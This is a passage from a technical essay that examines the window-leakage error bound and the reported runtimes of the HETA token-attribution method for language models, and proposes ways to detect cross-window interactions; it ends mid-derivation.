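Pramanik and colleagues describe the proxy as the discrepancy in attribution near window boundaries, but they give no formula and do not say how close to a boundary a token must be to count. Windowing raises the proxy to 0.021, and adding the low-rank Hessian lowers it to 0.010.

The proxy is meant to estimate the leakage term in HETA's error bound, which is the share of attention flow that passes through tokens outside the window. That share depends on the attention weights and the window. A low-rank Hessian changes neither, so it should not halve the leakage. The proxy is also above zero for two versions that use no windows, and computing curvature in only six layers gives a value of 0.012, higher than the value for windows with a low-rank Hessian.

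The proxy most likely measures any disagreement with full HETA near where window boundaries would fall. A value of 0.021 therefore does not mean that windows lost 2.1% of the attention flow, or that 2.1% of answers depended on evidence in different windows.

### What the averages can hide

The paper does not report how the losses were distributed, so a drop from 0.58 to 0.54 could mean that every input lost 0.04, or that about 7% of inputs fell to zero and the rest lost nothing (0.04 is 6.9% of 0.58). A failed ranking would probably still score above zero, since deleting almost any text may hurt the answer. If failures scored 0.30, 14% of inputs would have to fail to produce the same drop, and if they scored 0.50, half would. These percentages are calculations from the averages, not reported results.

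The loss could also come mostly from one dataset. If windows lowered AOPC by 0.12 on LongRA and had no effect on TellMeWhy or WikiBio, the three-dataset average would fall by 0.04. Only LongRA was designed to test long-range dependence. Even on LongRA, the model mostly has to connect one earlier word with the target, and an isolated window can preserve that connection if it contains both the word and a copy of the target.

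The paper does not break down its results by the distance between pieces of evidence or explain how the inputs reached 2,048 tokens. Three stories it prints as examples are 40 to 52 words long. With 50% overlap, at least one window would contain any such story in full. If the longer inputs were short stories surrounded by padding or unrelated text, the windows would rarely have separated two pieces of evidence.

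Even an input that actually has 2,048 tokens is only about 1,500 words long. These tests don't show what happens when pieces of evidence are 10,000 or 50,000 tokens apart.

Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that windowing "may under-capture rare global interactions that span multiple windows", but they do not measure how rare these interactions are. They add that the causal gate reduces the problem without eliminating it. The gate can credit a token whose influence passes through text outside the window, but only if that text is in the model's input. Even then, the gate only rescales the token's other scores.

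The workshop version, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, says that ablation studies found little mass in the off-diagonal part of the Hessian. That would be direct evidence that tokens rarely interact, at least for small changes to their embeddings. The conference paper doesn't include this measurement, and the estimator printed in it could not produce one.

### Do the reported numbers add up?

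Two tables list the same runtimes and AOPC values for three versions of HETA on GPT-J, although the inputs have 512 tokens in one table and 1,024 in the other. Full HETA takes 455 seconds per 1,000 examples and has an AOPC of 0.61. The low-rank version takes 330 seconds and has an AOPC of 0.59. The version that computes curvature in only some layers takes 305 seconds and has an AOPC of 0.57, even though it uses six layers in one table and four in the other.

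Doubling the input should at least quadruple the work of masking every token. One table may contain values copied from the other, or its caption may give the wrong input length. The workshop version contains the same repetition.

The times are also too short for the algorithm as printed, and not only for GPT-J, where masking alone would take about 160 seconds per example and the reported total is 1.3. The same estimate for Llama-3.1 gives

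$$2 \times 70 \times 10^9 \times 2{,}048^2 \approx 5.9 \times 10^{17}$$

operations per example. This would take an A100 about 31 minutes at its peak speed. The reported time is 2.4 seconds, enough for two or three passes through the model when the method needs 2,049, before any work on the Hessian.

Undocumented shortcuts could explain part of the gap. Reusing computation would at best halve the time, though masking only a small sample of tokens could save far more. Quantisation, which stores and processes numbers at lower precision, might make the model four times as fast, but masking would still take nearly 8 minutes without reusing computation. The inputs may also have been much shorter than stated. At peak speed, 1.3 seconds is enough to mask every token in a GPT-J input of about 180 tokens, which would be consistent with the short example stories.

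The memory figures suggest quantisation too. In 16-bit precision, a 70-billion-parameter model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, but Pramanik and colleagues report peaks of 50 to 75 gigabytes on one 80-gigabyte A100. The weights would need fewer than 6 bits each to fit within the lowest figure. The code could instead have kept some weights outside the A100's memory, which would slow it down, but the paper mentions neither method.

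Another memory figure offers evidence about whether the tests used isolated or full-context windows. Processing isolated 512-token windows one at a time should take about a quarter of the activation memory of a 2,048-token input, while full-context windows should have almost the same peak memory as the full input. The reported figure is 72% of the full input's memory, which fits neither design unless the code processed about three isolated windows at once.

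The AOPC values may still be right, because a shortcut in masking could change the runtimes greatly and the rankings only slightly. But if the code scored only a sample of tokens or ran on short inputs, the test did not compare full and windowed attribution on 2,048 tokens, and the drop of 0.04 is not a sound estimate of how much accuracy windowing loses.

### An experiment that would measure the loss

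A better test would plant the evidence, as in the Hagazin prompt, but use two facts the model must combine. One passage could give a delivery date and another could say how many days after delivery payment is due, with unrelated text around them. The experimenters would first check that the model answers correctly with both passages and fails with either one alone. One control would use a single passage that gives the payment date, and another would use two passages that each give it.

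The distance between the passages should vary from well under 256 tokens to well over 512. Distances between 256 and 512 tokens make it easier to isolate the effect of a window boundary. With 512-token windows and a stride of 256, two tokens 384 apart share a window if the first is fewer than 128 tokens after a window's start. Moving 128 tokens of filler from the end of the text to the beginning can therefore separate a pair that shared a window, without changing the words or the distance between the two facts. If the scores get much worse, the boundary is probably responsible.

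The test would score each input with the same method under three conditions: on the full text without windows, on the full text with scores rescaled in each window, and on isolated windows. The second condition would show how much of the loss comes from merging alone. Leave-one-out masking of short passages would suit this test better than HETA because, on the full text, it captures the interaction between the two facts.

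The main result should be the share of inputs in which both facts rank above all the filler, reported separately for each distance. In the control with two copies of the same date, full-context leave-one-out would give both copies a score near zero, so that control needs Shapley values or a test that masks both copies together.

If 300 inputs for each combination of distance and evidence type produced no failures, the failure rate would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Six distances and three types of evidence would require 5,400 inputs. If each input had 2,048 tokens and 64 passages, scoring every passage with a 6-billion-parameter model would take about 8 hours at an A100's peak speed, and isolated windows would add less than 4 hours. Real runs would be slower, but the experiment would still take little enough compute to repeat on a smaller set of inputs with 16,000 or 32,000 tokens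 each.

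## Can the error be bounded in advance?

For most language models, no one has a useful bound on the windowing error, meaning one that doesn't require computing the full-length scores first. Pramanik and colleagues prove a bound for HETA, but one of its constants is wrong, another is too large to be informative, and it omits one source of error. A more direct bound uses the Hessian blocks that connect different windows, but it is reliable only when interactions are weak. The only firm guarantee applies to models in which every attention layer is local, because text beyond a certain distance then cannot affect the answer.

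### HETA's theorem

Pramanik and colleagues compare two scores for token $i$. One uses the whole text and the full Hessian. The other, marked with a tilde, uses a single window of $W$ tokens around the target and a rank-$k$ Hessian:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i(\beta S_i + \gamma \mathcal{I}_i), \qquad \widetilde{\text{Attr}}_i = \widetilde{M}_i(\beta \widetilde{S}_i + \gamma \widetilde{\mathcal{I}}_i)$$

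Their Theorem A2.6 limits the gap:

$$\big|\text{Attr}_i - \widetilde{\text{Attr}}_i\big| \le \underbrace{\epsilon_M(W)\,(\beta S_i + \gamma \mathcal{I}_i)}_{\text{window leakage}} + \underbrace{\beta\, c_d\, \tau_k}_{\text{discarded Hessian}} + \underbrace{\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\big(\varepsilon_{\text{orig}} + \varepsilon_{\text{mask}}^{(i)}\big)}_{\text{shifted predictions}}$$

As before, $M_i$ is the gate, $S_i$ the curvature, $\mathcal{I}_i$ the KL divergence, and β and γ their weights. The curvature here is the appendix's version, the sum of the absolute values of all entries in token $i$'s rows of the Hessian. The other symbols are:

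| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\epsilon_M(W)$ | The share of the gate's attention flow that passes through tokens outside the window |
| $\tau_k$ | The size of what the rank-$k$ Hessian leaves out |
| $c_d$ | A constant that converts one measure of a matrix's size into another |
| $\mu$ | A floor under every next-token probability in the window, with or without token $i$ masked |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}$ | The sum of the absolute differences between the full-text and windowed next-token probabilities |
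| $\varepsilon_{\text{mask}}^{(i)}$ | The same sum when token $i$ is masked in both texts |

To derive the bound, add and subtract $\widetilde{M}_i(\beta S_i + \gamma \mathcal{I}_i)$. The gap becomes

$$(M_i - \widetilde{M}_i)(\beta S_i + \gamma \mathcal{I}_i) + \widetilde{M}_i\big[\beta(S_i - \widetilde{S}_i) + \gamma(\mathcal{I}_i - \widetilde{\mathcal{I}}_i)\big]$$

so the error comes from changes in the gate, the curvature and the KL divergence.

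For the gate, Pramanik and colleagues assume that a window only removes paths. The gate can then change by at most the flow on the removed paths, $\epsilon_M(W)$.

For the curvature, they use the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the Hessian, which measure its strength in different directions. The best rank-$k$ approximation keeps the largest $k$, and the size of the remainder is

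$$\tau_k = \|H_T - H_k\|_F = \sqrt{\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \sigma_{k+2}^2 + \cdots}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the singular values are 3, 2 and 1 and the approximation keeps only the largest, the remainder has norm $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. HETA's curvature sums absolute values instead of squares, so the proof needs $c_d$ to convert between the two.

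The proof bounds how fast the KL divergence can change as the probabilities change. The divergence can change faster when the probabilities are smaller, which gives the factor $1/\mu$. The proof then drops $\widetilde{M}_i$ from the last two terms, since a gate never exceeds 1.

### Testing the constants

Pramanik and colleagues set $c_d = \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in one embedding. For a matrix with $n$ entries, the sum of absolute values can be as large as $\sqrt{n}$ times the Frobenius norm. Token $i$'s part of the Hessian has $d$ rows and $Td$ columns, so the correct constant is

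$$\sqrt{d \cdot Td} = d\sqrt{T}$$

The printed constant fails for a row of four ones with $d = 1$ and $T = 4$. The row's absolute sum is 4 and its Frobenius norm is 2, so the inequality would require $4 \le 2$. Pramanik and colleagues apply the correct rule to the whole Hessian elsewhere in the same appendix.

For embeddings of 4,096 numbers and an input of 2,048 tokens, the constant should be about 185,000 instead of 64. That is the worst case, in which the whole remainder lies in one token's rows. If the remainder were spread evenly over all tokens, the constant would still be 4,096. In the worst case, even a remainder of $\tau_k = 0.001$ would allow a curvature error of 185, compared with the curvature of 0.4 used in the "Yin" example.

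The factor $1/\mu$ is just as serious. GPT-J's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the smallest token probability cannot exceed 1/50,000, and $1/\mu$ is at least 50,000. A shift of 0.001 in the probabilities then allows an error of up to about 50 nats, the natural-log units of the KL divergence, whereas masking "Yin" in the earlier example gave a divergence of only 1.76 nats. In practice the least likely token has a far lower probability than average, and if it were one in a trillion, the same shift would allow an error of up to a billion nats.

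The inequality for the KL term also needs a stronger assumption. Pramanik and colleagues put the floor only under the windowed distributions, so a full-text probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose there are just two possible tokens:

| Distribution | Full text | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Token $i$ masked | 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| KL divergence | 6.21 | 0.51 |

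The true gap is 5.70, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 2.0 for $\mu = 0.1$ and a total shift of 0.2. Applying the floor to all four distributions makes the inequality hold. It also allows a smaller factor, $\log(1/\mu)$, for $\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}$, but the factor for $\varepsilon_{\text{mask}}^{(i)}$ remains $1/\mu$.

### The missing error and the leakage term

A deeper problem is that the curvature term compares the full-text Hessian with a low-rank version of itself. A method that truncates the text would compute the Hessian of the shorter input, and the theorem has no term for the difference between that Hessian and the full-text one. $\tau_k$ is zero whenever $k$ is large enough to keep every singular value, no matter how much the window changes the curvature.

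In the earlier example $f = xy$, with $x$ outside the window and $y$ inside it, $y$'s row of the Hessian has an absolute sum of 1 when both tokens are present and 0 when only $y$ is. If the full-text gate gives 0.9 to $y$ and 0.1 to $x$, and γ is set to zero to leave out the KL term, removing $x$ lowers the score of $y$ from 0.9β to 0. The theorem allows an error of only 0.1β, all of it from leakage. It avoids this counterexample only because Pramanik and colleagues define the approximate score using curvature from the full text. The theorem therefore describes a calculation in which truncating the text does not reduce the work of computing the Hessian.

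The leakage term is loose for a different reason. If the leakage is larger than a token's gate, the permitted error exceeds the token's whole score. The gate sums to 1 over all tokens, so its average over 2,048 tokens is about 0.0005. Even if the true leakage equaled the reported proxy of 0.021, the permitted error would be about 43 times the score of a token with an average gate.

Leakage also measures attention flow, which can differ greatly from the effect on the answer. If attention sinks at the start of the text receive 90% of the flow, a window at the end has a leakage of at least 0.9, even if the sinks contribute almost nothing to the answer. Conversely, a date that receives 1% of the flow may decide the answer. Pramanik and colleagues call attention alone "an imperfect influence proxy" after testing HETA against direct interventions in the model.

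### What survives of the theorem

The split into separate sources of error is still valid. If $H_W$ is the Hessian of the truncated text, filled out with zeros for the missing tokens, and $H_{W,k}$ is its rank-$k$ version, the gap is at most

$$|M_i - \widetilde{M}_i|(\beta S_i + \gamma \mathcal{I}_i) + \widetilde{M}_i\Big(\beta\|\Pi_i(H_T - H_W)\|_1 + \beta\|\Pi_i(H_W - H_{W,k})\|_1 + \gamma|\mathcal{I}_i - \widetilde{\mathcal{I}}_i|\Big)$$

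The missing term is the one containing $H_T - H_W$. Keeping the gate $\widetilde{M}_i$ also makes the bound much tighter. The gates sum to 1, so the weighted total of the token errors cannot exceed the largest error of any one token. Pramanik and colleagues instead replace each gate with 1 before adding up the errors, which multiplies the curvature error by 2,048.

The gate's own change can be smaller too. If the window only removes paths and rescales the rest, then for a token inside the window

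$$\widetilde{M}_i - M_i = \epsilon_M(W)\,\widetilde{M}_i - \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the flow that token $i$ itself loses. With a windowed gate of 0.02, a leakage of 0.1 and no lost flow of its own, the token's gate changes by 0.002, while the theorem allows 0.1. In isolated windows this is still only approximate, because the model recomputes its attention weights.

Two changes to HETA would remove the worst constants. If the curvature used the Frobenius norm, $c_d$ would be 1, as Pramanik and colleagues note. If the score measured the absolute difference between the two probability distributions instead of their KL divergence, its error could not exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{orig}} + \varepsilon_{\text{mask}}^{(i)}$. Two shifts of 0.001 would then allow an error of 0.002 instead of 50 or more. However, a change in a very small probability would barely affect this score, while it can noticeably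 affect KL divergence.

But none of this gives a bound in advance. Measuring $\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}$ takes one full-text pass, and measuring $\varepsilon_{\text{mask}}^{(i)}$ takes another for every token, which windowing was supposed to avoid. Pramanik and colleagues suggest estimating the leakage on other inputs, but this gives an average and doesn't bound the error for the input in question.

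An average such as perplexity can be badly misleading here. In *CItruS*, Bai, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied methods that discard most of a model's stored intermediate results as it reads a long document. These methods preserved perplexity but often lost the details needed to answer a question. Bai and colleagues had Mistral 7B Instruct choose the 20 most important stored positions twice, once using a piece of the document and once using the final instruction. The two choices overlapped by less than 20% in the middle layers.

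### A bound from the Hessian between windows

A more direct approach bounds the missing interactions themselves. With disjoint windows, the loss is the full gain minus the sum of the window gains. Expand the target to second order around the fully masked input, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in token $i$'s embedding when one unmasks it. Every term that involves only one window cancels, which leaves

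$$\Big|g(N) - \sum_k g(W_k)\Big| \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\substack{(i,j)\text{ in different}\\ \text{windows}}} \|\Delta_i\|\,\|H_{ij}\|\,\|\Delta_j\| + O(\|\Delta\|^3)$$

The norm $\|\Delta_i\|$ is the length of the embedding change, and $\|H_{ij}\|$ is the largest factor by which the Hessian block can stretch a vector. The sum counts each pair twice, as $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$, so it has a factor of one half. Pramanik and colleagues give almost the same formula for the error of adding up token scores, but their sum runs over all pairs. Like the earlier calculation with dividends, the windowed formula assumes that running the model on an isolated window gives the same output as masking everything outside it.

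For a small example, let $a$ and $b$ be in one window and $c$ in another, with one number for each embedding and a baseline of zero:

$$f = a + b + c + 0.5ab + 0.6ac - 0.2bc$$

At $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, the full effect is 5.2. The windows produce 4.0 and 1.0, for a total of 5.0, so the loss is 0.2. The bound is $1 \times 0.6 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 1.0$, five times the actual loss, because it adds the sizes of two interactions that partly cancel.

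This overestimate can be very large on real inputs. Four disjoint windows of 512 tokens have 1,572,864 pairs that cross a window boundary. If every pair had an interaction of one millionth of a nat, the bound would be about 1.6 nats. With random signs, the actual loss would typically be about 0.001 nats.

The bound can also be too small. If we add $0.7abc$ to the function, the full effect rises to 6.6, but neither window contains all three tokens, so the loss rises to 1.6. The new term's second derivatives are all zero at the baseline, so the second-order bound stays at 1.0, below the real loss.

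An exact version of the bound, with no remainder, uses the largest value of $\|H_{ij}\|$ over all partly unmasked inputs between the baseline and the real text, rather than the Hessian at one point. In the example, the block for $a$ and $c$ is $0.6 + 0.7b$, which can reach 2.0, and the block for $b$ and $c$ is $-0.2 + 0.7a$, which can reach 0.5. The bound is then $2.0 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3.0$, which is above 1.6.

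For a language model, nobody can search all those partly unmasked inputs. Estimating the blocks at one point may reveal a strong interaction but cannot rule one out.

### Influence along attention paths

Another way to limit interactions is to limit how much a passage can affect the answer. The interaction between passages A and B is the difference between A's effect with B present and its effect with B absent. If neither effect can exceed 0.01, the interaction cannot exceed 0.02.

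Barbero and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derive a limit on influence by adding up the routes from an input token to the last position. In each layer, information can stay at its position or move to a later one through attention. Leaving out the constants for normalisation, the bound has the form

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial e_i}\Big\| \le C\,\Big[(A^{(L)} + I)\cdots(A^{(1)} + I)\Big]_{T,i}$$

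Here $y_T$ is the model's final internal state at the last position, $A^{(\ell)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $\ell$, and $C$ depends on how much the rest of the model can amplify a change. A token with no route to the last position has no influence on $y_T$, and the earliest tokens have the most possible routes.

This product is almost the same as attention rollout, except that rollout halves both parts of every factor. Over 32 layers, that makes rollout smaller by $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion times. A token with a rollout score of 0.001 could therefore have a bound of 4.3 million times $C$. The similarity to rollout gives the leakage term some theoretical basis, but because of the difference in scale, a small leakage does not guarantee a small error.

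The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing one token can change where other positions attend. For example, the words "clause 14" in passage A may lead the model to attend to clause 14 in passage B, and the formula omits this effect.

A Lipschitz constant would bound the effect of such changes. It is a number $K$ such that changing a function's input by some amount changes its output by at most $K$ times that amount. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

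Three tokens with the one-number embeddings $0$, $R$ and $-R$ show why. If attention scores are products of embeddings, the first token's attention weights are all one third. A slight change to its embedding shifts weight between $R$ and $-R$, which changes the output by about $2R^2/3$ times the change in the embedding. That factor is 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$, and it grows without limit as $R$ increases.

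Normalisation layers in real models keep the inputs to attention within a limited range, so a particular model can have a finite constant. That constant would probably still be too large to be useful, because the constants of successive layers multiply. If each of 32 layers could amplify a change tenfold, the bound for the whole model would be $10^{32}$.

### An exact limit from local attention

The path argument gives a firm result when some tokens have no path to the target. If every layer attends only to the most recent $w$ positions, including the current one, information can move at most $w - 1$ positions per layer. As DeLise and Cromelin (2026) show in *Thinking Outside the Box*, the maximum distance after $L$ layers is

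$$R = L(w - 1)$$

*Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two layers and a three-token attention window. The last position can use information from five tokens: itself and the four before it.

Any token more than $R$ positions before the one that predicts the answer has exactly zero influence, and all its interactions are zero too. Truncating the context to at least the last $R + 1$ tokens before the answer therefore loses nothing, provided that tokens keep their position numbers or the model uses only relative positions. With four layers of 128-token attention, $R$ is 508, so a 512-token window is exact. Most models have a much longer reach. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096-token attention, $R$ is 131,040.

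Windows farther back than distance $R$ need no computation, because every token in them scores zero. Scoring them in isolation with the question copied to the end would be a mistake, because it could bring a distant password close enough to the question to get credit for an answer it could not have affected in the original text. Within distance $R$, passages in different windows can still interact, so the architecture does not guarantee an error bound there.

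Keeping the first few tokens visible as attention sinks changes the limit only slightly. Those tokens can affect every later position directly, but they cannot carry information from later text. A window that includes the sinks and the last $R + 1$ tokens is still exact if the tokens keep their original position numbers.

A single layer with full attention removes the guarantee, because information can stay at a distant position through the local layers and then move to the end of the text in one step. Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026, repeats a pattern of three layers with 2,048-token attention and one with full attention. The three local layers alone would reach back 6,141 tokens, but the full-attention layers make every earlier token reachable.

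Other hybrids have no cut-off even without full attention. Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, combine four-token attention windows with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates at every token. This memory can carry information from any earlier token, so the window size does not limit how far back the model can reach.

### How far information travels in practice

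The formula for $R$ gives the greatest distance information can travel, but useful information often travels much less far. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports that the effective reach of local attention seems to grow more slowly than the number of layers. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is proportional to the window size, regardless of depth.

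*LT2* (2026), which studies models that apply the same layers repeatedly, gives a calculation of this kind. It assumes that attention is uniform within a window and that each layer keeps a share α of a position's existing information, typically between 0.9 and 0.99. Only $1 - \alpha$ comes from attention. Covering a distance $d$ takes at least $\lceil d/w \rceil$ moves, and the paper gives the bound

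$$P(d) \le C(1 - \alpha)^{\lceil d/w \rceil}$$

With α = 0.9, each additional window reduces the bound by a factor of ten. *LT2* concludes that influence fades exponentially beyond two or three windows and that more repetitions do not extend its reach.

The formula omits the number of routes, so it does not support the conclusion about depth. Four moves could occur in any four of 32 layers, which allows 35,960 combinations. In the same simplified model with α = 0.9, about 40% of the influence passes through at least four moves, and about 9% comes from more than three windows away. With α = 0.99, the share from more than three windows away is about 0.002%. Strong retention can therefore make the reach very short at ordinary depths, but adding layers still extends it.

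*LT2* also finds that, without retention, influence is concentrated in a band whose width grows with the square root of the depth. But in a left-to-right model, the centre of that band moves back by about half a window per layer, so the typical distance of influence grows in proportion to the depth. Only the spread around that distance grows more slowly.

Uniform attention is a poor assumption for retrieval because a retrieval head can put most of its weight on one token. Tests on real models give a better idea of how far information travels. In Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues' study of sliding windows, Llama-3.1-8B was tested on retrieving one planted fact using 128-token attention with four sinks. In one version of the task, it scored 100% on inputs of about 500 tokens, 33.0% at 1,000, 22.8% at 2,000 and 9.2% at 4,000. With 32 layers, information could in principle travel 3,936 tokens,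 so every fact in the 2,000-token inputs was within that distance.

DeLise and Cromelin tested how much information survives after its source leaves a 512-token window. Their models read a secret code followed by filler text, then chose the code from four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. As each model read, it kept stored results for only the latest 512 positions, but those results could still carry traces of earlier text.

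| Model | Code just outside the window | Code 10 tokens outside, longer introduction | Code at least 32 tokens outside, with its definition at least 512 tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | Near chance | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | Near chance | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% | Near chance |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% | 39.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% | 62.9% |

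In principle, 32 layers of 512-token attention can reach 16,352 tokens. Both Qwen models lost the code almost immediately, while Muse Glimmer often found it even when both the code and its definition had left the window. Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer use local attention in their published designs, so they may have learned to pass information along. DeLise and Cromelin caution that the models differ in many other ways.

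Each model was also tested on only the last 512 tokens, with all stored results recomputed. HETA's theorem assumes this kind of truncation. When the code was one token outside the window, average accuracy was 24.4%, no better than guessing, although the models were almost always right with the full prompt. The predicted distribution must often have shifted a lot in these cases, so any bound that assumed a small shift would have failed.

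## How can the loss be detected on a particular input?

A forward pass over the full input is usually feasible even when full-length attribution is not, because the model needs one to produce the answer. A few more passes can show whether isolated windows have missed an interaction. The checks that need the least compute compare totals, others look for interactions between windows, and those that need the most repeat the attribution with different windows or on planted evidence.

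As a test case, suppose the invented contract has 2,048 tokens in four disjoint windows. Passage A, with the delivery date, is in window 1, the irrelevant price review C is in window 2, window 3 contains only filler, and passage B, with the payment term, is in window 4. As before, A alone raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.1, B by 0.5 and C by 0.2, and having both A and B adds another 3.4. The total increase of 4.2 takes the probability from 1.2% to about 80%.

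### Does any window contain the evidence?

Run the model once on the full input and once on each window with the question attached, then compare the full input with the best window:

$$\text{gap} = v(\text{all}) - \max_k v(W_k)$$

The short passes together process about as many tokens as one full pass. In the contract, window 4 raises the probability of the correct answer the most, but only to 2.0%. The gap is 3.7 nats, well above the 2-nat threshold that LongPPL uses to identify tokens that need distant text.

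A large gap can occur even when the windowed scores are correct. If A and B were independent clues worth 2.0 each, for example, no window would come close to the full effect. The scores can also be wrong when the gap is small. If both passages gave the payment date, either window would nearly match the full input, but scoring each window in isolation would credit the same fact twice.

Running the question alone is also useful. If the model already gives the answer a high probability, the gap will be small because the text has little to add. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods fail when the context overlaps with knowledge stored in the model's weights, so a small gap in such cases does not show that the attribution is reliable.

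### Do the scores add up?

Shapley values and integrated gradients should add up to the full effect. If $\phi_i$ is token $i$'s windowed score, the discrepancy is

$$r = \big[v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})\big] - \sum_i \phi_i$$

Computing the discrepancy $r$ takes no new passes beyond the ones on the full input and the question alone. With a complete method, the scores in each window add up to the window's gain, so the passes from the gap check give $r$ before any tokens are scored. In the contract example, the windows total 0.8 and $r$ is 3.4. A positive $r$ suggests evidence that works only in combination, and a negative $r$ suggests repeated evidence.

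Two other errors can contribute to $r$. Integrated gradients may use too few points, but comparing each window's scores with that window's gain can rule this out. Shortening the input can also change the model's calculation. Running each window again at full length, with placeholders for the rest of the text, measures this effect. Disjoint windows are best for this check because averaging over overlapping windows adds another discrepancy.

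The check does not work for leave-one-out, whose scores need not add up even without windows. It does not work for HETA either, because HETA's gate sums to 1, which makes the total a weighted average. Pramanik and colleagues argue that HETA's scores approximately sum to the full effect when interactions are weak. But for ten tokens with equal gates, no curvature and a KL divergence of 0.5 each, the scores total 0.25. The total is the same for twenty such tokens, though their combined effect should be about twice as large.

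Interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose that A and B add 0.1 and 0.2 alone but 1.8 together, an interaction of 1.5. Suppose also that windows 2 and 3 contain two copies of another clue, which add 1.5 each alone but only 1.5 together, an interaction of −1.5. The full effect and the sum of the windows are both 3.3, so $r$ is zero.

Masking part of the text can reveal the cancellation. Pramanik and colleagues define an error for any set of tokens $R$:

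$$\Big|\,v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all} \setminus R) - \sum_{i \in R} \phi_i\,\Big|$$

Masking windows 2 and 3 together lowers the target by 1.5, but their scores total 3.0. Testing each set takes one more pass. If each window has an even chance of being in the masked set $R$, a random set reveals the problem with probability 3/8, and eight random sets would all miss it about 2% of the time.

### Which windows interact?

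Masking whole windows, singly and in pairs, shows where the problem is. With everything else in place, the interaction between windows $k$ and $l$ is

$$\Delta_{kl} = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all} \setminus W_k) - v(\text{all} \setminus W_l) + v(\text{all} \setminus (W_k \cup W_l))$$

Four windows need one unmasked pass, four with a single window masked and six with a pair masked, or 11 in total. In the contract, the gain falls from 4.2 to 0.7 without window 1, to 0.3 without window 4 and to 0.2 without both. The interaction is

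$$4.2 - 0.7 - 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.4$$

and the other five pairs have interactions of zero. On real text they would not be exactly zero. Pairs of filler windows give an idea of how large an interaction can be by accident.

The number of passes grows quickly with input length. A 100,000-token input has 196 disjoint windows and would need 19,307 passes, which would take more than five hours at one pass per second. A method that starts with coarse blocks needs far fewer passes. It divides the text into halves, divides each half again, and continues down to single windows. It then masks every block in this tree once and computes the interaction between the two halves of each divided block. The tree has 391 blocks, so this takes 392 passes, including the unmasked one. Every pair of windows falls on opposite sides of exactly one division.

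If the two halves of a block interact strongly, the next step is to divide both halves and test the four combinations. The single-block results are already known, so each combination needs only one new pass. Finding one interacting pair takes at most 28 more passes, for a total of about 420.

Interactions of opposite sign between the same two blocks can cancel, and larger blocks make this more likely. Masking half of a document also produces an input unlike ordinary text. A large interaction between coarse blocks is therefore a reason to investigate further, while a small one is only weak evidence that the windows are independent.

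Pair masking can also miss evidence that appears three times. If three windows each contain a copy of the payment date, masking any two leaves the third, so every $\Delta_{kl}$ is zero. Running pairs of windows without the rest of the text detects this redundancy, because any two copies then have an interaction of −4.0. However, this version misses three passages that work only together, since no two have any effect by themselves. Pair masking detects that case, because the model loses the answer when any one of the three is removed from the full text, so using both versions covers both cases.

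### Why not test a random sample of token pairs?

Testing a random sample of token pairs can miss thousands of interactions. If 1% of all pairs interacted, a random sample of 300 pairs would contain none of them with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. Finding no interactions in the sample therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1% of pairs interact. A 2,048-token input has 2,096,128 pairs, so about 20,000 could still interact.

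Real interactions can be much rarer than that. If passages A and B have 15 tokens each, 225 token pairs connect them, or about one pair in 9,300. A sample of 300 pairs would have a 3% chance of including one of these. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 28,000 pairs, and even then masking a single word from each passage might have little effect.

One could restrict the sample to tokens with high leave-one-out scores on the full text. This works for necessary evidence, as in the contract, but it leaves out repeated evidence. Testing pairs of windows avoids this problem, since four windows form only six pairs and one can test them all.

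### Random signs and cross-window curvature

Hessian-vector products can test all pairs of windows at once. The idea comes from *The Hessian Penalty* by Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020). They trained image generators so that each input number would control one aspect of the picture independently of the others, by penalising the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which they estimated using random vectors of +1s and −1s.

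For windowed attribution, let $\Delta_k$ contain the embedding changes from unmasking window $k$, with zeros everywhere else. The number $c_{kl} = \Delta_k^\top H \Delta_l$ is then a second-order estimate of the interaction between windows $k$ and $l$. Give each window an independent random sign $s_k$, either +1 or −1, and let $z = \sum_k s_k \Delta_k$. Then

$$z^\top H z = \sum_k c_{kk} + 2\sum_{k<l} s_k s_l\, c_{kl}$$

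The first sum is the same for all signs, because $s_k^2 = 1$. In the second, each product $s_k s_l$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Products for different pairs are uncorrelated. For example, multiplying $s_1 s_2$ by $s_1 s_3$ gives $s_2 s_3$, which also has mean 0. The variance is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(z^\top H z) = 4\sum_{k<l} c_{kl}^2$$

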